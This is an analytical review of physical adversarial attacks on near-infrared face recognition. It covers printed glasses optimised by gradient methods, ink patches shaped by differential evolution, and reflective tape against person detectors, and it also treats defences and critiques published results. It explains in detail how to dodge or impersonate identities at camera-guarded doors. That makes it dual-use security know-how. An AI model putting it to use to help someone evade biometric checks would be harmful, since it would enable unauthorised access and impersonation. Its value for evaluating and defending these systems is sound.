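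Because glasses slip, heads turn and sensors add noise, the last addition is to maximise the average loss over many random variations of the scene. At each step, the program draws new variations and follows their average gradient. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this technique, called "expectation over transformation", in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints.

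Cohen and Sharif varied the glasses and the face separately. The glasses rotated by up to 2 degrees, moved by up to 2 pixels and changed size by up to 2%, with random noise on their grey levels. For the face, the program used several photographs of the attacker with slightly different poses, distances and lighting, and fitted the glasses to each. The complete objective is

average loss over the variations − ω₁ · total variation − ω₂ · printability penalty

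where ω₁ and ω₂ set the strength of the penalties.

These are small variations. Athalye and colleagues found that making an attack work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, and a pair of frames has a fixed area. For the visible-light glasses, Sharif and colleagues measured how head pose affected the attack on two types of network. On one, each degree the head turned sideways or tilted up or down cut the odds of success by about 6%, so a 10-degree turn nearly halved them. On the other, tilting the head up or down made the attack more likely to succeed. Results from nearly frontal NIR images therefore can't be extended to turned heads without testing.

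Penalties that made the pattern smoother and easier to print lowered the attack's success rate only slightly. Cohen and Sharif ran 512 impersonation attempts on stored images at each of 16 combinations of penalty strengths. The success rate was 92.18% with no penalties and 91.99% at the strengths they chose for printing. At the strongest settings, total variation fell from 347 to 22 and the success rate was still 87.69%. An attack evidently doesn't need fine detail to fool an NIR model, so a defence that only blurs the image may not help much.

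### Results on stored images and on real faces

For the digital tests, Cohen and Sharif added glasses to NIR photographs from CASIA NIR-VIS 2.0 without the printing constraints. They repeated each test ten times, with up to 1,024 photographs each time, and picked the impersonation targets at random. Besides the four models described earlier, they tested LightCNN-DVG with galleries of 100 and 10 people.

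For the physical tests, the researchers enrolled two men and a woman aged 28 to 31, using one visible-light portrait and 20 NIR photographs of each. Each volunteer wore a different pair of printed glasses for each combination of model and goal, making 36 pairs. The researchers took ten photographs per pair in a dark room lit by NIR lamps. The percentages in the table are shares of images, and each figure for printed glasses comes from 30 photographs.

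| Model | Dodging, digital | Dodging, printed | Impersonation, digital | Impersonation, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN | 100% | 93.33% | 90.92% | 100% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 100% | 100% | 91.01% | 96.66% |
| LightCNN-DVG, 100 people | 100% | 100% | 94.95% | 66.66% |
| LightCNN-DVG, 10 people | 100% | 100% | 98.78% | 76.66% |
| LightCNN-Rob (defended) | 100% | 96.66% | 52.66% | 36.66% |
| ResNeSt | 100% | 100% | 89.05% | 90.00% |

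On average, the printed glasses succeeded at dodging in 98.33% of photographs and at impersonation in 77.77%. The impersonation average rises to 86% when the defended model is excluded. The abstract gives 96.66% as the lowest dodging rate, but the rate for LightCNN was 93.33%.

Dodging worked in at least nine out of ten photographs for every volunteer against every model. Of the 18 pairs of glasses for impersonation, 12 worked in all ten photographs and two worked in none. The ten photographs of one pair are therefore not independent tests, and a model's average impersonation success rate depends heavily on which targets the three volunteers were randomly assigned.

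On stored images, the impersonation success rate rose as the gallery shrank, from 91.01% with everyone enrolled to 98.78% with ten people, as expected when there are fewer other people to match. With printed glasses, the rate was highest with the full gallery. Two cases account for nearly all of this reversal: one volunteer failed in all ten photographs with the gallery of 100, and another succeeded in only three with the gallery of ten. The stored-image results are therefore the better guide to the effect of gallery size.

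Ordinary glasses can also confuse a face recognition model. Sharif and colleagues added harmless frame designs to visible-light photographs, and one of their models misidentified the wearer 26.87% of the time until they included glasses in its training. Cohen and Sharif don't report a separate test with unpatterned frames, but their volunteers wore frames in the enrolled NIR photographs, and the accuracy tests included the volunteers. LightCNN-DVG misidentified 0.20% of the images in those tests, or about 12 of some 6,060. If those images included all 60 photographs of the volunteers, the model recognised the volunteers in at least 48. In that case, the printed pattern rather than the frames must explain most of its failures under attack. ResNeSt made about 540 errors in the same tests, so its overall accuracy doesn't show whether frames alone confused it.

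All the results take the highest-scoring identity as the model's answer, with no confidence threshold, so impersonation could succeed less often in a system that sets one. In the visible-light experiments by Sharif and colleagues, the glasses made the model identify the wearer as the target in 68% of video frames on average, but with confidence above the model's threshold in only about 37%.

### Glasses computed on the wrong model

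An attacker without access to the target model can compute the glasses using another model. Cohen and Sharif tested this by running the photographs from each attack through the other models. The table gives the shares of photographs in which the printed glasses achieved dodging and impersonation, in that order.

| Glasses computed on | Against LightCNN-DVG | Against LightCNN | Against LightCNN-Rob | Against ResNeSt |
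|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN-DVG | – | 63.33% / 36.66% | 63.33% / 30.00% | 0% / 0% |
| LightCNN | 43.33% / 33.33% | – | 40.00% / 26.66% | 13.33% / 0% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 30.00% / 23.33% | 23.33% / 0% | – | 0% / 0% |
| ResNeSt | 0% / 0% | 3.33% / 0% | 33.33% / 0% | – |

The three LightCNN models have a common origin, so it isn't surprising that they share weaknesses. ResNeSt is unrelated to them, and no printed impersonation transferred to or from it. The only sizeable dodging result involving ResNeSt was 33.33% against LightCNN-Rob, the rate that would result if one of the three volunteers succeeded in every photograph and the other two in none.

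Attacks transferred between models much better on stored images than with printed glasses. Dodging transferred between LightCNN models in 68.93% to 100% of cases, and ResNeSt misidentified about 40% of the images with glasses computed on a LightCNN model. Part of that 40% is ResNeSt's own error, since it gets about 9% of images wrong without an attack. Transfer probably dropped after printing because a pattern fools a model it was not designed for by a smaller margin, which printing errors then erase.

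Cohen and Sharif describe the transfer between LightCNN models as strong and expect known techniques for improving transfer to raise the rates. They didn't use any, so the rates in the table are not an upper limit. Still, the 98.33% and 77.77% apply to an attacker who has the right model. An attacker who knows only that a door uses some kind of NIR face recognition is closer to the situation in the ResNeSt row and column, where most attempts failed.

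Visible-light glasses transferred better between unrelated network designs. Sharif and colleagues found that 20–28% of successful dodging frames transferred in one direction between their two types of network and 44–52% in the other. The comparison is loose because their models had to distinguish only 10 or 143 people, and the transfer rates include only frames that had already fooled the original model.

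### Training on faces with rectangles

The defended model, LightCNN-Rob, uses adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks on a network and train it to answer correctly despite them. These attacks usually make tiny changes to all pixels. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) found that training on such changes gave poor protection against glasses, which make large changes to a few pixels. The paper's best model of this kind correctly identified fewer than 40% of faces under strong attacks with glasses and fewer than 70% with no attack.

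Wu and colleagues proposed training on rectangles instead. For each training image, a program slides a plain grey rectangle across the face to find the position that most impairs recognition, then uses PGD to fill the rectangle there with an adversarial pattern. The network learns to identify the person despite the rectangle. The rectangles covered about 10% of the face image, slightly more than a pair of glasses. The researchers reasoned that most physical attacks cover one limited part of the image, so a network trained this way should also resist shapes that weren't used in training.

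In their tests, the defence was far more robust against visible-light glasses than ordinary adversarial training was, but the tests were entirely digital and the face model distinguished only ten people.

Cohen and Sharif gave LightCNN-DVG this training, which barely changed its accuracy without an attack. The success rate of impersonation fell from 91.01% to 52.66% in digital tests and from 96.66% to 36.66% with printed glasses. The physical rate averages three volunteers who succeeded in ten, one and none of their ten photographs, so the digital rate is a steadier measure of the benefit. Dodging still succeeded in every digital test and in 96.66% of photographs with printed glasses.

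The defence did more against impersonation than against dodging, even though the rectangles used in training are untargeted, meaning they are designed to cause any error at all. The margins help explain why. Adversarial training reduced the average dodging margin on stored images from 0.50 to 0.36, which is still far above the zero that an attacker needs. It reduced the impersonation margin from 0.34 to 0.09, and many impersonation attempts then failed.

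The size of the gallery probably matters too. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier that could mistake a dodging attacker for only nine other people, whereas in the NIR test a match with any of about 360 strangers counted as success.

The defence helps more against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Glasses computed on the undefended LightCNN-DVG dodged recognition by LightCNN-Rob in 76.95% of stored images and 63.33% of photographs. An operator who keeps the defended model secret would therefore gain some protection, but not enough to rely on for a watchlist.

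### What remained of the case for near infrared

Cohen and Sharif concluded that NIR systems are not inherently more robust than visible-light ones. Their results show that an NIR image gives an attacker enough to work with. Every undefended model failed in more than 90% of dodging photographs, even though the program controlled only about 4,000 grey values and the printer could reproduce only a little over half of the grey scale.

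The experiment can't show whether NIR recognition is somewhat safer than visible-light recognition, because it included no colour system. The nearest comparison is with the later visible-light glasses of Sharif and colleagues, which achieved dodging in 97% of video frames and impersonation in 68%. The NIR figures of 98.33% and 77.77% are slightly higher, but each test was easier in some respects. The visible-light attackers moved their heads much more, which made their task harder on some models. However, they could switch to a new target when an impersonation failed, and did so in eight of twelve cases, while the NIR volunteers had to keep the first target they drew.

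The steady lighting that supporters of NIR recognition count as a strength may also help someone who wears a printed pattern. Printed colours look different from one photograph to the next when visible light changes. Sharif and colleagues had to model this effect, and without the model, one attacker's average dodging success fell from 88% to 40%. An NIR camera in a dark room supplies its own light at a fixed wavelength, so a printed grey should look nearly the same every time. Cohen and Sharif needed no such model, but they did not test the glasses in sunlight or beside another strong infrared source.

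### Why glasses are inconspicuous at best

Cohen and Sharif wanted the attacker to avoid suspicion and to have an innocent explanation if questioned. Glasses suit this because many people wear them. But bystanders can see the frames and the pattern on them, so the attack depends on people finding the glasses unremarkable.

Two research groups doubt that printed glasses would go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues said the 2016 colour glasses were so conspicuous that they would make people nearby suspicious. Xie and colleagues, who re-ran the NIR attack in 2025, made a similar complaint about the NIR glasses. Both groups were promoting a less visible alternative, and neither reports asking uninvolved people how noticeable the glasses were.

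Sharif and colleagues tested whether people could tell adversarial frame designs from real ones. They showed 301 people a mixture of both and told them that an algorithm had produced some of the designs. Participants judged the real designs to be real 61% of the time, compared with 34% for designs from the 2016 method that were meant for printing. A newer method, which trained a network to imitate photographs of real glasses, raised the 34% to 45%.

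As with the 2016 designs, the program that produces the NIR glasses makes the pattern smooth and printable but never compares it with real frames. Grey blotches may look less strange than coloured ones, and people passing in a corridor are less attentive than participants looking for fakes. The participants also saw flat pictures of frames, not glasses on a face. The 34% therefore gives reason for doubt but doesn't estimate how many people would notice the glasses. Cohen and Sharif did not run a study of this kind.

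Even glasses that perfectly imitated designer frames would not be human-imperceptible in the sense that applies to NIR attacks, because they change how the wearer looks in visible light. The printed greys look grey both to the eye and to the NIR camera. The method does not use the difference between visible and near-infrared light, which could hide a pattern from people while still showing it to the camera.

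Because the glasses are visible, staff at a gate can stop the attack completely by simply having the wearer take them off. Cohen and Sharif suggest that staff make sure nobody wears facial accessories during recognition, which they describe as relatively expensive but possible immediately.

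## How the transparent ink attack of 2025 works

Transparent ink avoids the visible pattern of Cohen and Sharif's glasses, but the attacker can't choose its shades. The ink and the lighting determine how much the skin darkens in the infrared, so the attacker can choose only the position and shape of the dark patches. Xie and colleagues published the ink attack in April 2025 and built it largely from techniques for hiding whole people from infrared cameras.

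### From printed colour to shape and material

A printed colour pattern has little effect on a thermal image. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, instead hid people from a thermal person detector with pieces of insulating material attached to their clothes. In a thermal image, the material has almost the same grey level all over. The simulated attack replaces some pixels of the original image with that grey:

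attacked pixel = (1 − *M*) × original pixel + *M* × patch pixel

The mask *M* is 1 where the material covers the person and 0 everywhere else. The choice of material fixes the value of the patch pixel, so only the mask is left to optimise.

Wei and colleagues used a white-box attack. They let each pixel of the mask take any value from 0 to 1 and used the gradient to lower the detector's confidence. This hid the person in every stored image, but the mask was a scatter of specks that nobody could cut out. They then added a penalty that kept the mask small and pushed its values towards 0 or 1, and a reward for mask pixels that clump together. The resulting compact patch hid the person in 93.60% of images.

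The patch's shape and position both mattered. The attack succeeded 59.68% of the time with the calculated shape in random positions, and 54.16% of the time with plain shapes, such as squares and triangles, in the calculated position. Plain shapes in random positions never worked. When a real person faced the camera from 4 metres away, the calculated patch hid the wearer in 94.67% of video frames.

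Much of the same team then developed a version that needs no gradients. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a single patch designed to hide a person from a thermal detector and a visible-light detector at once. Its outline is a smooth curve through movable points, each kept inside its own wedge-shaped sector so that the outline cannot cross itself. The team placed the points using differential evolution, a trial-and-error search that needs only the detector's confidence scores. The patches fooled both versions of YOLOv3, a common object detector, in 73.33% of stored image pairs, compared with an average of 5.23% for plain shapes of the same size in the same places.

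Success rates like these depend on the confidence a detector needs to report a person. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the patch found by differential evolution and tested it on thermal images at many thresholds. About 95% of attacks succeeded at a threshold of 0.8 but only 10% at 0.6, because the patch had lowered the detector's confidence only a little. Yong and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their criticism also applies to attacks on face recognition. Top-1 identification has no such threshold, so the gap between the scores of the first and second matches shows whether an attack succeeded comfortably or barely.

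### Why a lamp beside the lens helps

Niu and colleagues extended material-based attacks to near-infrared cameras. They covered clothing with two kinds of tape to attack person detectors used in night-time surveillance. Black insulating tape reflects little near-infrared light and looks dark to the camera, while retro-reflective tape looks white.

The white areas depend on where the lamps are. An ordinary surface scatters light in many directions, so only a small part of it reaches the lens. Retro-reflective tape sends light back to the lamp it came from, even when the tape is tilted. Surveillance cameras usually have lamps around the lens to save space, so light that returns to the lamp also enters the lens. The taped area can become bright enough to saturate the sensor. If the camera then lowers its exposure automatically, the rest of the picture gets darker. The attacker needs no battery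 or lamp because the camera supplies the light.

Each taped area is either black or white. Niu and colleagues divided a 3D model of the human body into 31 parts and gave each part one of these two values, which allows 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, patterns. To search them, they used a genetic algorithm that kept 1,000 patterns at a time. It scored each pattern by the detector's average confidence on 300 simulated images of bodies in different poses, seen from different positions. The patterns that lowered the confidence most were the most likely to be copied into the next round, where the algorithm swapped sections between patterns and occasionally switched a part from black to white or back.

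On real people, the taped pattern removed 76.22% of detections at 3 metres, 91.20% at 4 metres and 96.36% at 5 metres. Covering everything except the head in white removed about a third at most. In simulation, the benefit of the search varied greatly between detectors. Against the standard YOLOv5 detector, random patterns removed 12.88% of detections and the best searched pattern removed 56.23%. After Niu and colleagues trained the detector further on NIR images, the figures were 79.80% and 94.14%. The additional training images showed only 13 people, which may partly explain why almost any unfamiliar pattern confused the retrained detector. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a search is effective unless the researchers also test random patterns on the same model.

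Niu and colleagues suggest moving the lamps away from the lens as a defence. The light returned by the tape would then miss the lens, so the tape would no longer look white. However, it takes up space and lets objects block the light. This defence should do much less against a material that absorbs infrared, because such a material reflects less light in every direction. The ink attack uses only dark patches, so it does not depend on a lamp beside the lens as the white tape does.

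### Drawing four patches

Xie and colleagues start with a stored NIR photograph of the attacker's face, taken from the front. Software locates 81 facial landmarks and marks the area where ink may go, which includes the forehead and cheeks but not the eyes or mouth. The program then draws four patches and removes any part that falls outside this area.

Each patch has a centre with two coordinates and eight lengths. The lengths run outwards from the centre at intervals of 45 degrees, like the spokes of a wheel. For a centre at (*x*, *y*), the end of spoke *j* with length *l* lies at

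(*x* + *l* · cos(45° × *j*), *y* + *l* · sin(45° × *j*))

For example, if the centre is at (100, 80) and the first spoke has a length of 10, that spoke ends at about (107, 87). Every length must be between 2 and 20. The program then uses the eight ends to draw a closed B-spline, a smooth curve that is pulled towards the ends but usually doesn't pass through them.

Xie and colleagues call this representation novel and say that outlines drawn from freely moving points can overlap or grow too large. But according to Wei and colleagues, Chen and others had already used spokes from a central point to build patches in 2022, and the outlines came out too sharp to look natural. The smooth curve addresses this sharpness but also limits fine detail. If the curve is cubic, the usual choice when four neighbouring points control each segment, a lone spoke of length 20 among spokes of length 2 produces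 a bump that reaches only about 14 from the centre.

A patch drawn from spokes can't be a ring, hook or crescent, because a straight line from its centre to any point on its outline must stay inside the patch. Yong and colleagues criticise the shapes of Chen and others for this limitation. Using four patches eases the restriction, because two of them can overlap to form a more complicated outline.

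The length limits also cap the area of ink. If all eight lengths are 20, a cubic curve is almost a circle with a radius of 18. If the lengths are in pixels, four such patches cover about 4,100 pixels, which is 8% of a 224 by 224 crop (the same share that the glasses covered) but a third of a 112 by 112 crop. Xie and colleagues do not state the size of their images, so the maximum share of the face and the maximum size in centimetres are unknown. They say that the limits make the patches look like distortions from camera errors, but they do not describe testing this on people viewing the NIR image.

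To put the patches on the photograph, the program uses the same masking equation as Wei and colleagues, with *M* equal to 1 inside the trimmed patches. Once the ink's brightness is settled, the patches depend on

4 × (2 + 8) = 40

numbers, compared with about 4,000 for the glasses. Having a hundred times fewer numbers rules out most patterns, but it makes a search without gradients practical. An attacker who estimated a gradient by changing one number at a time would need about 4,000 queries for a single step with the glasses and about 40 with the patches.

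### What the search minimises

Let *f*(*c*) be the score that the recognition system gives to the match between the altered NIR image and the gallery portrait of person *c*. Xie and colleagues use one of two objectives, depending on the goal:

dodging: minimise *f*(attacker)

impersonation: minimise 1 − *f*(target)

Both objectives are simpler than the losses that Cohen and Sharif used, because neither includes a term for the other people in the gallery. In an invented example, one set of patches gives Anna a score of 0.33 for herself and 0.36 for Ben, while another gives her 0.30 for herself and 0.29 for Ben. Only the first set achieves dodging, but the dodging objective ranks the second higher because it gives Anna a lower score for herself.

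This may matter less if the scores are probabilities that add up to 1 across the gallery, because lowering one score would then raise others. Xie and colleagues describe the scores as probabilities but don't explain how they calculate them from the similarity of two faces. For impersonation, a probability above 0.5 would guarantee that the target ranks first, but below that, another person could still score higher.

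The published procedure also stops as soon as the highest-ranked set of patches succeeds, even if the winning identity has only a narrow lead. The high-margin term for the glasses was meant to produce a larger lead. A set of patches that barely succeeds in the simulation could fail on a real face after a small painting error.

### Finding the patches by differential evolution

Differential evolution improves many candidate solutions at once. Each candidate is a complete set of four patches, written as a list of 40 numbers. The search has four steps.

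1. **Initial population.** The program creates 40 random candidates within the limits and obtains a score for each.
2. **Mutation.** It makes a new list by taking one candidate and adding a scaled difference between two others.
3. **Crossover.** It builds a child by taking some numbers from this new list and the rest from an existing candidate, the parent.
4. **Selection.** It scores the child and keeps whichever of the parent and child is better.

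The program then repeats mutation, crossover and selection for up to 200 generations. In the most common form of mutation, the new list is

*a* + *F* × (*b* − *c*)

where *a*, *b* and *c* are different candidates and *F* is a scaling factor. Suppose that the first spoke of the first patch has lengths of 12, 18 and 6 in the three candidates and that *F* is 0.5. The new length is then 12 + 0.5 × (18 − 6) = 18. With lengths of 15, 20 and 4, it would be 23, and the program would have to bring it back within the limit of 20.

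The differences between candidates set the size of the changes. The candidates are scattered at first, so the search tries very different patches. As the better ones survive and become more alike, the search makes finer adjustments. It works without any explanation of why a patch lowers the score. A child replaces its parent only if it is better, so a candidate's score can't get worse from one generation to the next.

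Xie and colleagues give the population size and the number of generations, but not the form of mutation, the scaling factor or the crossover rate. Their pseudocode closely follows that of Wei and colleagues, who used 30 candidates and also 200 generations, and they seem to have carried over one line by mistake. Both versions sort the candidates from highest value to lowest and test the first for success. This is correct for Wei and colleagues, who maximise their measure of progress, but Xie and colleagues minimise theirs, so their first candidate would be the worst. The mistake may exist only in the written version, but anyone reproducing the experiment has to resolve it.

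Differential evolution does not guarantee the best patches. Yong and colleagues call this kind of search inefficient and say it rarely finds optimal solutions, though they tested it on person detectors. An attacker with full access to the model might find more effective positions and outlines for the same ink, so the ink results may understate what dark patches can do.

### Who could collect 8,000 scores

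The first population needs 40 queries, one for each candidate, and each generation needs another 40 for the children. If no candidate succeeds early, the total is

40 + 200 × 40 = 8,040

This assumes that the program stores the parents' scores. A literal implementation of the pseudocode would take about 16,000 queries because it evaluates both parents and children in every generation. Xie and colleagues do not report how many queries a typical successful search used.

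The query budget is this small partly because each candidate needs to work on only one photograph. To find a pattern that worked from many angles, Niu and colleagues scored 1,000 patterns per generation on 300 images each, or 300,000 images per generation. The procedure Xie and colleagues describe does not average over poses or positioning errors. Testing each candidate on just ten variations of the photograph would raise the maximum from about 8,000 queries to about 80,000.

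Xie and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are unrealistic because a deployed system reveals only the predicted identity and its probability. But many systems reveal less. A phone or door terminal normally shows only whether it has accepted the face. With only yes-or-no answers, differential evolution could not determine whether a rejected candidate was better than its parent.

An attacker with access to the scores would also need a way to test candidates, because the search submits altered image files, whereas a terminal takes its own photographs. He would have to feed images into the system behind the camera or repaint his face for each of thousands of candidates. Even if he could submit files, 8,040 queries at one per second would take more than two hours.

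Some people could meet both conditions. An employee of the operator or supplier, or a security tester, might have a test interface that accepts files and returns scores. Someone who bought the same recognition software could run the search privately. An attacker with the network itself could also obtain any number of scores, but he could then compute gradients and would not need a black-box search.

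An attacker can also get scores from online services. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) names face-matching services from Amazon Web Services and Tencent that return a confidence score for a pair of uploaded photographs. An attacker could use these as substitute models, but patches that work on them might not transfer to the network behind an NIR camera.

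Kim and colleagues also note that operators can detect attacks that need a huge number of adaptive queries, in which earlier answers determine the next images. Differential evolution works this way, and its queries should be fairly easy to recognise in a log because they would all show the same photograph with four dark patches in changing places. Kim and colleagues avoided adaptive queries by sending a fixed batch of 100 face images and using the scores to generate an entire artificial face. Amazon's service matched more than 93% of these faces to their targets at its default threshold. An ink attack can't reduce its queries this way, however, because four dark patches can't turn the attacker's face into an arbitrary generated one.

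### Predicting how dark the ink will look

The masking equation still needs a brightness for the patch. The simplest choice is 0, or pure black, but a real patch reflects some light. Xie and colleagues therefore use a reflection model to predict its brightness. The model has the form

reflectance = diffuse part + *D* · *F* · *G* / (4 · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂)

The diffuse part represents light that enters the skin, scatters and leaves in all directions. An absorbing ink reduces this part. The diffuse part is a constant in the model, so it stays the same when the head turns.

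The second part is specular reflection, the shine from the surface. The model treats the surface as a collection of microscopic mirrors tilted in different directions. *D* measures how many of them have the right tilt to reflect the lamp's light into the lens, and *F* is the share of light that each one reflects (not the scaling factor from mutation). *G* accounts for mirrors that block each other's light. θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the lamp and the camera from the direction the skin faces.

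For a lamp right beside the lens, these two angles are equal, and the shine depends mainly on how far the skin is turned from the camera. Xie and colleagues use Beckmann's formula for *D*, which in this case is

*D*(θ) = e^(−tan²θ / *m*²) / (π*m*² cos⁴θ)

where *m* is the roughness of the surface. They give no value for *m*. With an assumed value of 0.3, and ignoring the small effect of *G*, skin turned 30 degrees from the camera shines about one-seventeenth as much as skin that faces it.

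Xie and colleagues calculate the patch pixel by multiplying the original pixel by the reflectance and the lamp's intensity. The next table combines these two factors into one multiplier, which includes a constant 0.25 for the diffuse part and an additional 0.10 for shine where the skin faces the camera. All the pixel values and multipliers in the table are invented.

| Area of the face | Bare skin | Multiplier | Predicted patch | Patch set to black |
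|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead, facing the camera | 180 | 0.35 | 63 | 0 |
| Cheek, turned 30 degrees | 140 | 0.26 | 36 | 0 |
| Side of the face, turned 50 degrees | 100 | 0.25 | 25 | 0 |

On the forehead, a search with black patches would darken each pixel by 180 levels, but the predicted change from the ink is only 117. If a patch's effect were proportional to its area times its contrast, the real patch would have to be about 1.5 times as large to match the black one. Networks do not respond that simply, but a search that uses the predicted greys can compensate with larger patches or other positions, while one that uses black may stop at patches that are too small.

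Experiments with other materials support the idea that a patch's brightness matters. Yong and colleagues optimised thermal patches for several grey levels and found that success fell steadily as the patches became brighter. Niu and colleagues partly attribute their lower success at 3 metres to the insulating tape, which no longer appeared completely black at close range.

Cohen and Sharif measured how their printed greys looked to the camera, but Xie and colleagues report no comparable measurements for their ink model. They do not give the diffuse reflectance of treated or untreated skin, the surface's roughness, the share of light it reflects, the ink's thickness or the lamp's intensity. The model also needs the angle of the skin at every point on the face, which a single photograph does not record directly, and they don't explain how they estimated it. They also don't compare predicted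 pixel values with values from photographs of the ink on skin, which would be the most direct test of the model.

The original pixel already includes the reflectance of bare skin, so multiplying it by the reflectance of the treated skin would count reflection twice. The multiplier should be the ratio of treated to untreated brightness. The published formula can produce this ratio if the intensity term includes the necessary correction, but readers can't check whether it does without the values.

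Xie and colleagues are also unclear about when the program applies the model. They write that the model guides the search, but their pseudocode applies it only once, after the search has ended. At that point it could change the simulated picture but not the position or outline of the patches, so the attacker would paint the same ink on his face with or without it. The model can improve a physical attack only if the program uses it to render each candidate before requesting a score.

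## What the ink experiments found

Xie and colleagues tested the ink attack on stored photographs and then on painted faces. In their main result, optimised ink on painted faces misled the recognition models in 82.46% of video frames on average, compared with 64.18% for the printed glasses of Cohen and Sharif. Results differed greatly between models. Ink in random places also misled the models in about 46% of frames, so the search for good positions and shapes explains only part of the 82%.

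### Success on stored photographs

The digital tests covered three face datasets (CASIA NIR-VIS 2.0, BUAA-VisNir and Oulu-CASIA) and four models (LightCNN, LightCNN-DVG, LightCNN-Rob and ResNeSt). The ink has one success rate for dodging and one for impersonation in each of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, or 24 in total.

| Attack on stored photographs | Average success rate |
|---|---|
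| Ink, dodging | 79.15% |
| Ink, impersonation | 51.78% |
| Ink, both goals together | 65.46% |
| Glasses, with full access to the model | 79.09% |

The paper's text gives 65.45% as the ink's average for dodging, but the 12 dodging rates average 79.15%. The 65.45% figure matches the average over both goals, so the text understates how well the ink dodged recognition. The text also puts the ink 13.64 percentage points behind glasses computed with full access to the model, a gap based on the same 65.45% average (79.09 − 65.45 = 13.64). The ink's 79.15% and the glasses' 79.09% do not show that the two dodge equally well, because the glasses dodged recognition every time in the original experiments on stored photographs.

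A dodging rate of 79% is still high for an attack that can only darken four patches of skin. Impersonation worked about half the time, but that average is hard to apply to a particular system because the three collections range from 80 to 725 people. Impersonation with the glasses became easier as Cohen and Sharif reduced the number of people enrolled, so the average may overstate how often impersonation with ink would succeed against a gallery of several hundred people.

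### The glasses had less access to the model

In the black-box comparison, the ink search could use the scores of the model under attack, while Xie and colleagues computed the glasses on one model and tried them on another.

Attacks using glasses were already known to transfer poorly between some of these models. In digital tests by Cohen and Sharif, impersonation transferred between LightCNN models in 25.00% to 66.99% of attempts, but in no more than 0.39% when either model was ResNeSt. Dodging glasses computed on ResNeSt misled the LightCNN models in 1.32% to 20.04% of attempts. An attack fitted to the target model has a large advantage over one that depends on transfer, whatever material it uses.

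The black-box comparison helps someone choose between the two published methods without access to the model's gradients, but comparing ink with glasses as materials would require giving both searches the same access. Cohen and Sharif note that a white-box attack can serve as the basis for a black-box one that estimates gradients from queries. Estimating them one pixel at a time would take too many queries, because the ink attack's maximum of 8,040 would allow only two steps, whereas the original attack took 400. A method that uses fewer queries per step, for example by giving whole blocks of the glasses a single grey, might work within that limit, but nobody has reported testing one against the ink.

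The white-box comparison has the opposite bias, favoring the glasses attack, because that attack could use the model's gradients and the ink attack could not. The glasses attack performed better there, so the abstract's claim that the ink improves on earlier attacks in the digital domain holds only where the glasses attack had to rely on transfer from another model.

### An unexplained difference in the glasses results

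One result from the re-run differs so much from the original that it casts doubt on the white-box comparison too. Xie and colleagues report that the glasses achieved impersonation 25.07% of the time when the attacker had full access to LightCNN-DVG and the photographs came from CASIA NIR-VIS 2.0. Cohen and Sharif reported 91.01% for the same attack, model and dataset. Neither paper explains the difference, though a change to the attack, the model or the test in the later paper could have caused it.

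The original paper makes several explanations unlikely:

- **Printing constraints.** The penalties for rough patterns and unprintable greys never brought impersonation below 85.15% when Cohen and Sharif tested them.
- **A simpler objective.** The least successful of the six impersonation losses that they tried still worked in 72.07% of attempts.
- **A defended model.** Impersonation succeeded in 52.66% of attempts even against LightCNN-Rob.

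None of the paper's digital white-box tests with glasses gave a rate near 25%. A combination of changes might have, but the paper includes no test of one.

Other details could matter and are harder to rule out. Cohen and Sharif downloaded trained versions of LightCNN and ResNeSt but trained LightCNN-DVG themselves with its developers' code, so two networks called LightCNN-DVG can differ. A different choice of impersonation targets could also change the rate. The original search started with uniform grey glasses, at level 76 out of 255, and could change each pixel by one level at each of its 400 steps. A pixel needs 179 steps to get from that grey to white, so a much shorter search could not have reached the brightest patterns. There is no evidence that the re-run used a shorter search, or that the model or the targets caused the difference. Cohen and Sharif published their code, so another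 group could test these explanations by varying one setting at a time.

If the 79.09% for white-box glasses is an average of 24 rates, as the ink's 65.46% is, then replacing the doubtful 25.07% with 91.01% would raise it only slightly, to about 81.8%. The problem would matter much more if whatever caused the doubtful result had also weakened the glasses in the other tests, including the physical one.

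### Ink on real faces

In the physical test, Xie and colleagues compared optimised ink, ink in random places and printed glasses as dodging attacks. Volunteers moved their heads in front of an NIR camera, and each test used 35 seconds of video, or about 350 frames. The success rate is the share of these frames in which the attack succeeded.

Across the four models, optimised ink succeeded in an average of 82.45% of frames, compared with 64.18% for glasses and 45.99% for random ink. The paper's text gives slightly different averages for optimised ink (82.46%) and random ink (45.84%), but the differences are too small to matter.

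Ink led glasses by 18 points on average, but it did better on only two of the four models, and glasses did better on the other two. Ink's leads were much larger. The differences across the four models sum to about 73 points in its favour, so it must have led by at least 37 points on average where it won. "More effective than glasses" is therefore true of the mean but would mislead an operator who ran one of the two models on which glasses did better.

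The results for ResNeSt also need to be seen separately, because it failed under almost any ink:

| Ink on real faces | ResNeSt | Average of the other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 95.42% | 78.1% |
| Random | 90.91% | 31.0% |
| Difference | 4.5 points | 47.1 points |

The averages in the last column are calculated from the four-model means and the ResNeSt rates. On ResNeSt, the search added less than 5 percentage points to the success rate of randomly placed ink, so a rate of 95% against this model is evidence that the model is fragile rather than that the search is good. On the three LightCNN models, optimised ink succeeded about two and a half times as often as random ink. This is the best evidence in the paper that the position and shape of the patches matter on a real face.

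The random ink is the most useful control in any of the NIR face experiments so far, because it separates the effect of dark patches on the face from the effect of choosing those patches well. Cohen and Sharif reported no results for glasses printed with a random pattern.

### What would happen without ink

Xie and colleagues did not report a video of the same volunteers making the same head movements without ink. They give the models' accuracy without an attack as 100%, but that figure is for ordinary face images and doesn't show how often the models fail when a head turns. ResNeSt made errors even on the mostly frontal photographs that Cohen and Sharif used to measure its accuracy, so it would probably make some errors on a video of moving heads without ink.

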